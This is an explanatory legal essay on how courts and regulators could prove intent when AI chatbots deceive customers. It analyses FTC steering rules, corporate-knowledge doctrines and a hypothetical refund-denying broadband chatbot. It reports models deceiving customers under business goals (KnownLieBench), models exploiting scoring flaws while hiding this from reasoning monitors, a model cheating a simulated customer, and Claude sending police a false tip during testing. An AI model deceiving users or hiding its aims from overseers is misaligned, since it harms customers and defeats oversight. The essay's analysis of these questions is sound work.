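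The main limit on the ban is that the practice must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* exclude lawful persuasion and manipulation that is unlikely to cause significant harm. One lost broadband refund would very probably not count as significant harm, but a chatbot persuading people to give up their savings might.

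### What records change when intent is not an element

After finding a violation, the court or regulator has to decide who pays and how much. The company's state of mind often matters to that decision, even under a statute that doesn't require proof of intent or knowledge.

A Texas customer can recover an economic loss without proving that the company knew of the deception, but can receive up to three times as much if it actually knew. Judges who set FTC civil penalties must consider the company's "degree of culpability", and EU authorities that fine companies under the AI Act must consider whether the breach was intentional or negligent. An executive at the broadband company could also be personally liable. American courts generally make individuals pay for a company's violation of Section 5 only if they took part in it or could have controlled it. The courts generally also require that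 the person knew of the violation, was recklessly indifferent to the truth, or suspected fraud and avoided confirming it.

Refunds can depend on similar evidence. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the FTC could not obtain money for consumers through the injunction power it had used for decades. If a deceptive practice breaks no specific rule, the FTC must now win an order in its own proceedings, then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. An engineer's warning about false refund denials would help the FTC show this.

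The FTC's case over Amazon Prime gives some idea of how records affect a settlement. The Commission accused Amazon of enrolling people without their consent and making it hard to cancel. It relied partly on a statute that requires clear terms and simple cancellation whatever the seller intended, but it still had to prove knowledge to obtain civil penalties. The FTC publicised internal documents, including one in which Amazon staff called unwanted subscriptions "an unspoken cancer". In September 2025, days into the trial, Amazon settled for $2.5 billion, including a $1 billion civil penalty, without admitting wrongdoing. A jury was about to see the documents, though outsiders cannot tell how much they added to the settlement.

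### The FTC's proposal on steering

In its earlier AI cases, the FTC mostly challenged false advertising, such as a claim that a chatbot could replace a lawyer. On 1 July 2026, it proposed a policy statement that would also apply Section 5 to how companies design their systems. President Trump had ordered the statement in December 2025, asking the agency to address state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs". The Commission voted 2–0 to publish the proposal, according to the FTC's announcement.

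Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* sets out the reasoning, which comes down to four premises:

1. AI companies represent, expressly or by implication, that their systems aim for the best output that technology and resources allow.
2. Consumers therefore reasonably expect a system to pursue their own objectives, and accuracy in particular, unless the company tells them otherwise.
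3. A company that deliberately steers outputs toward a different objective, without adequate disclosure, defeats this expectation.
4. The difference is material, because consumers rely on the outputs when they make decisions.

Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* quotes the FTC's conclusion that such companies "are likely to deceive". The company's reason for steering makes no difference. The proposal's examples include a developer that secretly trains a model to correct "historical injustices" in its factual answers, one that gives in to public pressure over political topics, and one that changes outputs to avoid liability under Colorado's AI law.

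A company can avoid the problem by disclosing its objectives, but a line in the terms of service is not enough. According to the FTC's summary, reprinted in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the company must make clear that it prioritises objectives other than those consumers requested or would expect. The distinction between steering and hallucinations appears in a footnote.

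The weakest part of the proposal is its argument that federal law overrides any state law that forces a company to deceive its customers. The former FTC policy director Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, points out that a company could satisfy both laws by adjusting its system as Colorado requires and disclosing the adjustment. ICLE, a law-and-economics research centre that favours uniform national rules, likewise knows of no state AI law that makes it impossible to comply with Section 5.

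On 31 August 2026, a month after comments closed, the FTC's entry in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, still described the document as a proposed statement. Even a final version would not be binding, because a policy statement only announces how an agency reads the law. But the FTC could test the theory in court without a final statement, because the theory rests on an existing statute.

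### Why design records become decisive

To prove steering under the proposal, the FTC has to show that someone deliberately directed the system toward a particular objective. That person's motive remains irrelevant, as it always has been under Section 5.

The alleged falsehood is about purpose, because the company has implied that its system serves one purpose while designing it to serve another. Courts have long accepted such reasoning. In *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885), company directors said they were borrowing money from the public to expand the business, but they wanted it to pay pressing debts. Lord Justice Bowen reasoned that the state of a man's mind "is as much a fact as the state of his digestion", so he treated the misstated purpose as a misstated fact.

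In the refund example, versions C and D give customers the same false answer. In version C the company rewarded the model for keeping customers, which the FTC could call steering toward an undisclosed objective. In version D nothing in the prompt or the training encouraged the lie, so the steering theory would not cover it. The chat transcripts cannot distinguish the two cases, but the reward settings can. (The FTC could probably still pursue version D in the ordinary way, because the company's own support desk misstated the company's own terms. A hallucination about somebody else's refund policy would be harder to call deceptive.)

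The proposal shows how little the FTC can establish without such records. Sayyed notes that its main evidence that companies secretly train models to distort facts is a single news story about an employee's remarks. Sayyed suggests that the FTC use its powers to collect information from companies before it settles the policy.

Lawyers are already advising clients to create the records that this theory would make important. Steptoe recommends that companies identify competing objectives in their governance documents and record decisions about steering. FDD, a national-security think tank, asks the FTC in its supportive comment, *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), to treat records of data sources as support for a company's accuracy claims and as a sign of good faith. Such records could also be the FTC's best evidence against a company. A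 memo explaining that engineers lowered the weight on factual accuracy to reduce complaints is good governance, but it is also close to an admission of steering. The outcome would then depend on what the company had told its users.

### Objections to the theory

Consumers may not expect a system to have only one objective. The FTC cites a finding that people accept AI outputs without further checking more than 90% of the time, but Sayyed replies that this is evidence of reliance, not of what people think the developer was aiming for. Someone could rely on a chatbot while assuming it balances accuracy against safety, legality and tone. The proposal concedes that systems pursue several objectives at once and that consumers often expect this. Sayyed therefore wants surveys or similar evidence for each company's claims, and the FTC's older policy on deception supports this when an advertisement's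 implied meaning isn't obvious. The objection is much weaker for the refund chatbot, because customers probably expect a company's support desk to want their business but not to misstate the refund terms.

"Accurate" is also hard to define for a general-purpose chatbot. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) accuses the FTC of misunderstanding how developers build AI systems and what accuracy means. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026) contrasts a medical classifier, which testers can check against known diagnoses, with a language model, which may have many acceptable answers to one question. A request for marriage advice has no best answer against which a regulator could measure distortion. But the groups accept that individual facts in an answer can be right or wrong. Sayyed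 proposes confining the policy to claims that someone can verify, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint or consulted the sources it named. That would keep most of the policy's value to consumers and remove much of the dispute.

ICLE objects that companies already disclaim accuracy. OpenAI has stated that accuracy "will never reach 100%", and Anthropic warns in its terms that outputs may contain material inaccuracies even if they appear accurate. ICLE also considers a slogan such as xAI's "truth-seeking AI companion" closer to ordinary sales talk than to a promise. This is a good answer to a complaint about errors but a poor one to a complaint about steering, because users who are warned that a model may get things wrong are not told that the company has directed it toward something other than their question.

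Sayyed has a better point about consistency. The proposal exempts some safety refusals and cybersecurity limits, although an undisclosed refusal also diverts users from what they asked for. Its examples of unacceptable objectives are mostly left-wing. If the test is what consumers expect, neither the political direction of the steering nor the FTC's approval of the objective should matter.

This selectivity adds to the constitutional problem. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court held that social media platforms engage in protected expression when they choose which posts to display and how. ICLE argues that developers exercise similar editorial judgment when they select training material and set policies for outputs. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation imagine the FTC ordering a newspaper to carry a prominent notice that it puts ideology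 before accuracy, an order that would plainly be unconstitutional. *Moody* did not settle whether developers' choices are protected in the same way, and Justice Barrett's separate opinion left open whether a choice made by a language model expresses any human's view.

The First Amendment is likely to be a serious obstacle if the FTC challenges a model's account of history, but a minor one if the FTC challenges a seller's false statement about its own refunds, because the Constitution does not protect misleading commercial speech. ICLE accepts that the FTC can pursue concrete, material misstatements in advertising and marketing.

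As an alternative to judging outputs, the three advocacy groups propose requiring companies to publish their system prompts. They argue that this might survive a constitutional challenge because the text already exists and the company would not have to characterise its own values. They cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported some degree of prompt transparency. Publication would expose the refund instruction in version A and the retention target in version B, but not the steering in version C, which happened in training.

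## Whose state of mind counts when a model produced the falsehood

Any law that requires knowledge or intent applies only if someone had it. That person is easy to identify when a sales clerk lies about refunds, but when a chatbot gives the false answer, the human most closely involved may be an engineer who never thought about refunds.

Suppose that the broadband company's system prompt contains only "maximise retention", as in version B, and that knowledge of the problem is scattered across the company:

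- The engineer who wrote the prompt was thinking of discount offers.
- A tester saw the chatbot deny refunds in 6 of 50 test chats but assumed that the company did not owe those customers anything.
- A billing clerk knew that it did, but never saw the tests.
- The head of support approved the launch after reading a one-page summary that did not mention refunds.
- Complaints then arrived for three months, and the company changed nothing.

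None of these people lied. A court could look for a guilty state of mind in the model, its programmer, a responsible officer, the combined knowledge of the employees, or the systems the company runs, and the result depends heavily on which it picks.

### The model itself

Nobody can sue or prosecute an AI model. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) note in *Operational Agency* that Idaho and Utah have passed statutes against AI personhood. But a model's intent might still be evidence about the people behind it. This is one reason Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, tried to define intent in a way courts could apply to software.

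Ashton bases the definition on criminal law. Roughly, an algorithm directly intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, could recognise the result, foresaw that its action might cause it, and aimed at it. The result need not be likely, since an assassin who makes an improbable long-distance shot still intended to kill. It also need not be the final goal. In a 1960 English case, a man bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption, and the court held that he had still intended to corrupt a public official.

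*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward et al., 2024) proposes a test that is easier to calculate. An agent intends an outcome if the outcome explains its choice. This is the case if another action would serve the agent just as well were the outcome guaranteed to happen whatever the agent did.

Take two refund chatbots that send customers the same false denial. Engineers trained one to keep customers, and its score is the percentage who stay. They trained the other to match the company's help page, which is out of date. The scores are invented:

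| Chatbot | Situation | Score for telling the truth | Score for denying the refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to keep customers | Ordinary chat | 30 | 50 |
| Trained to keep customers | Customer will believe there is no refund whatever the chatbot writes | 50 | 50 |
| Trained to match the help page | Ordinary chat | 20 | 90 |
| Trained to match the help page | Customer will believe there is no refund whatever the chatbot writes | 20 | 90 |

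If the customer would hold the false belief anyway, the retention chatbot has no reason to prefer the lie. It therefore lied to create that belief, so it intended the belief on Ward's definition. The help-page chatbot would still prefer the denial, so the customer's belief was a side effect. The retention chatbot also intended the false belief on Ashton's definition, because the belief is a means to keeping the customer, much like the corruption of the mayor.

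The scores are hard to find because a deployed language model no longer receives rewards when it talks to a customer, and it may have learned something other than what the engineers rewarded. Ashton expects an algorithm's foresight to be easier to observe than a person's, but concedes that some systems trained by trial and error never explicitly predict the results of their actions. Researchers can approximate Ward's test by changing the conversation and checking whether the model's answer changes, though this is more evidence of a tendency than proof of what happened in one chat.

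Even a clear finding that the model intended the lie would not be enough to convict the company. Someone who helps another person commit a crime is an accessory, but a model cannot commit a crime, so its owner cannot be an accessory to one. Ashton claims only that a recognised definition of algorithmic intent would make it harder for owners to say they did not know what their system was trying to do.

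### Engineered goals as evidence about the makers

Mukherjee and Chang take this further with what they call operational agency. They would have a court examine three features of the system as stand-ins for what the law normally looks for in a person, without deciding whether the model has a mind. The goals engineers built into the system stand in for intent, its ability to predict outcomes for foresight, and its safety design shows how much care its makers took.

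The goals are in files that a court can inspect, such as a reward function or a fine-tuning dataset. In Mukherjee and Chang's example, a reward function designed to get around copyright protection would be direct evidence of specific intent to infringe. A goal of "Maximize user engagement at all costs" would instead suggest recklessness or negligence if it foreseeably led to harmful content. The broadband company's "maximise retention" is closer to the engagement goal, so a court using Mukherjee and Chang's method would probably not find that anyone meant to deceive customers.

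This result seems right, and the method is useful because it does not depend on finding an incriminating email. But engineers can build in a goal by accident, as happened with Anthropic's faulty reward settings, and a model can learn to pursue something its engineers never rewarded. The system is most convincing as evidence of its makers' purpose when someone reviewed the goal, saw what it produced and kept it.

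Mukherjee and Chang's argument about foresight is less convincing. They argue that a developer cannot claim ignorance of risks identified in the system's own logs, just as a drug company cannot call a side effect unforeseeable when its clinical data predicted it. They extend this to "embedded knowledge", meaning whatever the training data reflects. On that view, the developer of a model trained on much of the internet would have notice of nearly every known fraud, because the training data describes them. They accept that courts would still have to work out the limits. Even so, what a careful developer should have foreseen is enough for negligence but not for fraud under *Derry v Peek*.

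Some scholars would rather avoid having to prove anyone's state of mind. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) proposes that when a model behaves very much like an intentional wrongdoer, the victim should be able to take a negligence claim to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. It would also expand the duty of care to cover economic and emotional harm of this kind. A customer could then recover the lost refund, but would not have shown that the company committed fraud.

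### The programmer

The leading decision on programmers' knowledge is *Quoine v B2C2* (Singapore Court of Appeal, 2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 was a trading firm that used it. In April 2017 Quoine failed to update several of its systems, and the exchange ran out of ordinary orders. Its software then forced some customers to buy ether, a cryptocurrency, at the best price available. The only sell orders left were B2C2's automatic ones, priced at about 10 bitcoin per ether, roughly 250 times the market price.

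Quoine cancelled the trades, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the buyers had been mistaken about the price and that B2C2 knew it. But no human at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened. A majority of the court looked to the state of mind of Maxime Boonen, who had programmed the software. They considered whether he knew, or should have known, that anyone accepting such a price would be acting by mistake, and whether he was trying to take advantage of that.

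He was not. The trial judge had found that Boonen set the extreme prices mainly to keep the software running and protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. Boonen thought it unlikely that anyone would pay them and had never considered how the exchange's forced purchases might lead to that. The court concluded that he would have had to foresee "a perfect storm of events".

The reasoning that a programmer need foresee only the type of mistake, not the particular one, carries over well to chatbots. The broadband engineer would not have to know which customer the chatbot would mislead or when, as long as the engineer knew that it would deny valid refunds and meant to profit from that.

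The relevant period runs from the programming until the contract. An engineer who wrote an accurate instruction in February, learned in March that refunds had begun, and left the instruction running to keep customers would have the necessary knowledge. Knowledge gained after the contract does not count. Quoine relied on an email that Boonen sent the morning after the trades with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". The Singapore Court of Appeal found it irrelevant to what he had known beforehand, and added that it hardly suggested he had set a trap.

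The court confined its approach to deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input, so a judge can trace an output back to the programmer's choice. Nobody typed the refund denial in version B, and the model might answer the same question truthfully on the next attempt. There may also be no single programmer, since one engineer wrote the prompt, others at the developer chose the rewards, and contractors rated the training examples. A court could adapt the test by asking whether any of these people knew their contribution would produce false denials, but on the facts above none of them did.

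One judge, Lord Mance, dissented. According to *Algorithmic Contracts*, he thought a court could set a contract aside if the mistake would be obvious to a reasonable person. This avoids having to find a programmer, and it would suit a trade that no human would have accepted. But his approach offers little help in deciding whether somebody committed deceit, which is a more serious step than undoing a contract.

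### A responsible officer

English law traditionally identified a company with the few people who controlled it. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), Tesco had advertised washing powder at a reduced price, but one shop ran out of the cheaper packets and charged a customer more. The shop's manager had failed to check. The House of Lords treated the manager as someone other than the company, so Tesco could blame him and avoid conviction. For economic crimes such as fraud, a 2023 statute now attributes the acts of a wider group of senior managers to the company.

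American law is usually broader. A company is generally liable for fraud by any employee acting within the scope of the job, however junior. In securities cases, though, many courts require that one person had both the guilty state of mind and a sufficient connection with the false statement. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in *Southland v. INSpire* (2004) that judges should look at the state of mind of the officials who made, ordered or approved the statement, or supplied information for it.

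This rule fits chatbots badly because nobody approves their individual sentences. The head of support at the broadband company approved the launch without knowing about the false denials. If the head of support had suspected a problem with refunds and asked for them to be left out of the summary for that reason, that could be willful blindness. Otherwise, the approval is evidence of carelessness.

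People looking for a responsible individual can also end up blaming whoever was closest to the harm. Mukherjee and Chang recount that after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and instead charged the safety driver. xAI has blamed individual employees for instructions given to its chatbot Grok. Such an account may be true, but it also suits the company, and a court should ask why one employee could change the instructions alone.

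### The sum of what employees know

If only one person's complete knowledge counted, companies could avoid guilt by keeping their employees from sharing information. *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987) is the best-known response to this problem. A customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for less than that amount. The bank had to report such withdrawals to the government but did not, and a jury convicted it.

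The trial judge had told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the total of what its employees knew. If one employee knew one part of the reporting rule, another knew a second part and a third knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. The First Circuit approved the instruction, reasoning that "Corporations compartmentalize knowledge" (quoted by Mukherjee and Chang). But there was also evidence that individual employees knew about the duty to report, so the decision is weaker support for relying on combined knowledge alone.

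Under this rule, the broadband company knew that its chatbot was giving customers false information, even though no single person knew it. The tester knew that the chatbot was denying refunds, and the billing clerk knew that the company owed those refunds.

Other American appeals courts disagree about whether this works for fraud:

| Court | Approach to a company's guilty state of mind | Likely result for the refund company |
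|---|---|---|
| Fifth Circuit, *Southland* (2004) | Look at the officials behind the statement, and do not add up employees' knowledge | No scienter |
| Seventh Circuit, *Tellabs* after its return from the Supreme Court (2008) | Infer it without a named culprit if the falsehood was so dramatic that senior people must have known | Probably none at a 12% failure rate |
| Second Circuit, *Dynex* (2008) and *Jackson v. Abernathy* (2020) | Possible without naming a culprit, but employees' knowledge must connect to the statement | Doubtful |
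| Sixth Circuit, *Omnicare* (2014) | Count those behind the statement, plus senior managers or directors who ratified, recklessly disregarded or tolerated it | Depends on which managers saw the complaints |
| D.C. Circuit, *SAIC* (2010) | No addition of innocent employees' knowledge under the False Claims Act | No knowledge |

The Seventh Circuit illustrated its rule with a hypothetical about General Motors. If the company announced that it had sold a million SUVs in a year and the true number was zero, someone senior must have known, even if investors could not say who. A refund chatbot that denied every request for three months would be a fair equivalent, but one that denied six requests out of 50 would not.

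The main objection to adding together what different employees knew is that it can make a company guilty when none of its employees are. This objection is most persuasive where the law requires intent. Combining what the tester and the clerk each knew can fill in the facts, but it doesn't create an intent to deceive that neither of them had. In a 2009 fraud case against tobacco companies, the D.C. Circuit said it was dubious about "collective intent", which seems right. The case for adding is stronger where a statute requires only knowledge, particularly if the company could easily have put the tester and the clerk in the same meeting.

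### The company as shown by its systems

Elise Bant, an Australian law professor, argues in *Rethinking Corporate Groups* (2025) that a company reveals its state of mind through the systems, policies and practices it actually uses, so there is no need to find an employee whose state of mind counts as the company's. A system exists to coordinate behaviour toward some end, so running one is deliberate. The company can also be taken to know the features that make the system work, because otherwise the system would work only by coincidence.

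Bant illustrates this with a cook who claims to be following a cake recipe but produces pancakes. Somebody watching would conclude that the cook meant to make pancakes, and the cook would have to prove it was a mistake. A broken food processor might be enough to prove that. But if the cook made pancakes every week and never changed the method, nobody could believe it was a mistake. This would be true even if the cook used a machine, or if an assistant was daydreaming while adding the flour.

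The broadband company's written policy may promise honesty about refunds, but Bant would infer the company's intent from the answers its chatbot actually gives. Missing steps would also count as evidence, such as the lack of any way for the tester to reach the billing team. The three months of unanswered complaints would be the most damaging fact, because a company that learns of an error and leaves it in place is making a choice. Bant's is the only one of the five approaches that finds a purpose to deceive in a company where every individual is innocent.

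Judges have partly adopted it. The High Court of Australia's *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024) concerned a private college whose students paid with government loans. Recruiters had been signing up people who did not understand the courses or could not benefit from them. The college removed its two safeguards, a check-up call to new students and a practice of withdrawing those who never took part. Sparke Helmore's *High Court of Australia rules on corporate systems unconscionability and directors accessorial liability* reports that the court unanimously found the college had acted unconscionably.

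The court reached this result without evidence that the decision-makers wanted students to suffer, according to Ashurst's *High Court finds removing customer safeguards can lead to unconscionable conduct*. An executive who had been acting chief executive for part of the time was liable as an accessory because he knew the essential facts, whether or not he regarded the conduct as unconscionable.

Justice Gordon, citing Bant's work, wrote that corporations "think" and act through systems. Justice Edelman separately developed a similar idea. Cheong counts Justices Steward and Beech-Jones as supporters of this reasoning, but Bant says only that this is arguable and calls the court's endorsement partial. Edelman required that people with authority over the company had approved the system, while Gordon accepted that a system could develop from everyday practice. Bant prefers Gordon's version because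 executives could otherwise avoid responsibility by remaining unaware of what their staff had done for years.

The orthodox objection is that a company has no mind to reveal. The Law Society Journal says a corporation "can only think and act through human actors", though it acknowledges the High Court's recent change of direction. A second worry is that the theory may treat every persistent failure as deliberate. An understaffed company can ignore complaints for three months without wanting customers to be deceived, but under Bant's approach it would have to prove that it didn't want this.

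Trained models are hard to fit into the theory for another reason. Bant assumes that companies know the critical features of the systems they deploy successfully, and that code "has no autonomy in decision-making". Those assumptions fit a billing program well, but a company can run a language model successfully for months without anyone there being able to explain why it denies certain refunds. It is then unclear whether the system is working according to its terms or malfunctioning when it denies them.

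For this reason, deliberate changes to the process around the model are better evidence of intent than the model's behaviour alone. If the broadband company had once sent refund questions to human staff, knew why it did so, and removed that step to keep more customers, its case would look much more like the Australian college's.

### Blaming the machine

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by claiming that the system caused the harm autonomously. It can still contest causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else shares the fault. Utah adopted a narrower rule in 2024 for its consumer-protection laws, under which a company cannot avoid liability by saying that generative AI made the offending statement. The tribunal in the Air Canada case reached much the same conclusion without such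 a statute.

These laws remove an excuse, but they do not establish anyone's state of mind. AB 316 stops defendants from arguing that the AI acted by itself. In a fraud case, the claimant must still prove that someone at the broadband company knew the statement was false, and the company can still deny it. With careful drafting, its lawyers may be able to present the excluded defence as that denial.

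### Knowledge divided between developer and deployer

The company that trained the model may know things that the broadband company does not, and vice versa:

| Fact | Does the developer know? | Does the deployer know? |
|---|---|---|
| The model tends to put a commercial goal in the prompt ahead of the customer | Probably, if it tested for this | Only if someone tells it or it runs its own tests |
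| The prompt contains "maximise retention" | Not unless someone looks | Yes |
| The company owes these customers refunds | No | Yes |
| Customers are complaining | Only if the deployer passes this on | Yes |

Together, these facts amount to knowledge that the chatbot will mislead customers. But the rule in *Bank of New England* combines only what employees of a single company know. Bant's theory could go further, because it allows a coordinated group of companies to reveal intentions, usually the parent's, through a common system. A standard subscription contract would be far from enough to show that a developer and one of its thousands of customers were running a common system.

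Communication between developers and deployers matters more in practice. In the EU, developers of general-purpose models must document the models' capabilities and limitations for companies that build on them. A deployer learns almost nothing from a general warning that answers may be wrong. A warning that the model has misled customers when told to maximise retention would be hard to ignore, and an engineer who read it before writing "maximise retention" would be in a much worse position than the engineer in the example.

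A developer can also learn about its model's falsehoods through complaints from deployers. Once 40 different retailers have reported false refund answers, the developer can no longer attribute them to one customer's bad prompt. Storing the deployers' chat logs is weaker evidence that the developer knew, for the same reason that courts have refused to infer executives' knowledge from their access to company data.

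### Whether written reasoning shows intent

Ashton quotes an English judge who told a murder jury that they could not "take the top of a man's head off" to see what he intended. Many current models write working notes before they answer, and these seem to offer a way to see what the model intended. If the chatbot's notes read "the customer will leave if I mention the refund, so I will say there isn't one", a lawyer would want to show them to the jury.

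The reasoning a model writes out before it answers is often incomplete. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at the answer. In the cases where they switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. The researchers also trained models on tasks where exploiting a flaw in the scoring earned points. The models almost always exploited the flaw, but in most of the test environments they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

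Suppose the 25% figure applied to the refund chatbot, and the notes would mention retention in only 1% of chats where it played no part in the answer. A note that mentions retention would then multiply the odds that retention drove the false answer by 25, making it strong evidence of what influenced the model. A note that doesn't mention it would multiply those odds by 0.75 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.76, which is too small a change to make the note a good defence.

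A model's written reasoning is more reliable evidence when the model needs it to complete the task. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind, in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), found that models had much more difficulty hiding their aims in tasks they could not do without written reasoning. A model can tell a customer that there is no refund without any written reasoning, so what it does write is less reliable in such cases.

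Training can also make the notes less revealing. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model when its notes revealed a plan to cheat on coding tasks. After enough of this training, the model still cheated but stopped writing about it, so its behaviour would have seemed better to anyone reading only the notes.

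Anyone who relies on a model's notes in court needs to find out whether the developer's training penalized what the model wrote in them. If the developer applied such a penalty on purpose, knowing its likely effect, that decision would be evidence about the developer's state of mind.

The notes are evidence about the model. In a test designed by Andon Labs, Claude cheated a simulated customer because "every dollar matters". This clearly shows how a profit goal led to the cheating, but it doesn't show that anyone at Andon Labs wanted customers to lose money. Showing that would require evidence that a person had read such notes and let the model continue.

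### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved killing. According to *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* (Anderson, 2026), Anthropic had told the model to make up example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out. One of the pages was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, which has a form for public tips.

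The model wrote "I may have information regarding this case" and "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area". It left the name and contact fields blank, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026), and the police complained about the delay.

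Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of behaviour that the company had not intended, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic describes the real-world impact of the cases it found as minimal and considers them much less serious than its models' earlier cybersecurity incidents. It notified the agencies involved and briefed the White House.

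Pennsylvania makes it a crime to pretend to give the police information about an offence while knowing that one has none. The sentence about recalling someone in the area was false, and it did not come from any witness. It is harder to say whether anyone knew that.

The model had only the text of the page and had not seen anyone in Philadelphia. Under Ashton's definition, it matters that the model could have left the form alone and may well have been able to infer that a reader would take the tip seriously. But the most natural reading of the task is that the model was trying to complete a form. If so, it would have sent the same words even if the police already believed that a witness existed, and under Ward's test it did not intend to deceive them. This conclusion is a guess, because training might have given the model some other aim.

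The engineers who set the task correspond to Boonen. They knew that the model would act on real pages, some of which have forms. The *Quoine* test does not require that they foresaw a murder inquiry, but it does require that they expected false statements to real people and tried to take advantage of them. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that they did. Letting a model carry out invented tasks on random live websites, without blocking it from submitting forms, looks careless and possibly reckless.

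Combining what different employees knew doesn't obviously help show that the company knew of the falsehood. One employee may have known that the test used live sites, and another that models invent details when they fill in forms. Together, those facts show a risk of false submissions, but they don't amount to knowledge of this particular one.

Bant's approach is the least favourable to Anthropic, because the test went roughly as its design allowed. In Philadelphia, the instruction was to perform the tasks. It is easier to call a separate incident that Anderson mentions a malfunction, because there a model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before submission. Still, Anthropic gained nothing from a false tip, and it responded as Bant's cook would after a real mistake, by reporting the problem and restricting its models' internet access during testing.

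On this evidence, probably nobody knew in July that Anthropic's model was giving the police false information. A reviewer who read the transcript the next morning would have learned this too late to make the tip a knowing falsehood, just as Boonen's email came too late to affect the trades. But from then on, the company would have known that the police had a false tip, and any further delay in telling them would have been somebody's decision.

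## System prompts and behaviour policies as evidence of purpose

A company's instructions to its chatbot are often the most direct evidence of what the company wanted customers to hear. An instruction to state a falsehood is the strongest evidence of intent to deceive. An instruction to withhold information is weaker evidence, and an instruction to pursue a goal that a falsehood would happen to serve is the weakest.

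### Three kinds of instruction

Version A of the refund chatbot has written instructions to tell customers, falsely, that no refund is available. The text proves that its author wanted customers to hear this, and further wording can settle whether the author knew it was untrue. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), by researchers at Notre Dame and three other universities, uses a similar order for a fictional retailer. The model must deny card refunds, give "a plausible-sounding reason" and reassure anyone who becomes suspicious. It succeeds only if the customer "never realizes a refund to their card was actually available", which shows that whoever wrote the order knew customers could get a refund.

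An instruction to withhold information, such as "do not mention refunds", can have innocent explanations. The company may want short chats, or may leave refunds to another team. The instruction suggests an intent to deceive much more strongly if it applies even when the customer asks about refunds. It can also affect how we interpret the rest of the prompt. In version A, an instruction not to link to the refund page would undermine the author's claim to have believed the denial. In version B, an engineer who wrote "do not mention refunds" beside "maximise retention" could no longer claim to have been thinking only of discounts.

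Version B's goal is weak evidence of intent until a claimant can show that it made the model lie and that someone at the company wanted or expected it to.

### How often a commercial goal leads to lies

The effect of a goal can be measured. The Notre Dame group's benchmark, KnownLieBench, tested 18 models as customer-service agents in eight settings, including airline refunds, security deposits and subscription cancellations. Before each chat, the researchers asked the model a neutral question about what the company owed the customer. They counted only the cases in which the model answered correctly, which removes most falsehoods that come from ignorance.

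Each model then handled the same cases under three prompts. One told it to resolve the request accurately. Another gave it a business goal of avoiding the payout and did not mention lying. The third ordered it to deny the claim and give a false explanation. These are the percentages of chats with a false claim for four of the models, averaged over customers with different levels of trust:

| Model | Accuracy prompt | Business goal | Order to deceive |
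|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 | 2 | 37 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 | 24 | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2 | 53 | 86 |

Across all 18 models, the average was about 24% with the business goal and 69% with the order to deceive.

For some models, this is strong evidence of causation. DeepSeek-V4-Pro made false claims in 53% of chats with the goal and 2% without it, so roughly 96% of the false claims made with the goal would not have happened without it. Outside debt collection, the models also invented a policy in 82% to 96% of the lies that the researchers classified, which came from both the business-goal and the order-to-deceive chats. The broadband company therefore can't disprove causation by pointing out that its prompt contains no false sentence.

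However, the business goal in the experiment was harsher than version B's. The refund prompt told the model to avoid a cash refund "by any means available to you" and warned that a payout would count as a serious failure. Version B's goal, "Maximise retention", would probably produce fewer lies.

Whether anyone expected the lies depends partly on which model they chose. A team that had seen these results would have little reason to expect a retention goal to cause false denials with GPT-5.5, but plenty of reason to expect it with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The same two words in a prompt could therefore be innocent at one company and reckless at another. But an order to deceive is evidence of its author's purpose even if, as with GPT-5.5, the model disobeys and tells every customer the truth.

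### Proving what the prompt contained

The best evidence that an instruction was live during a customer's chat is a log of the full text that the model received. A version history, which records each edit, its time and the account that made it, is the next best. It could show that someone added the refund denial a week after the refund scheme began. But several engineers may share an account, so approval records are useful too, especially if the person who requested the change gave a reason.

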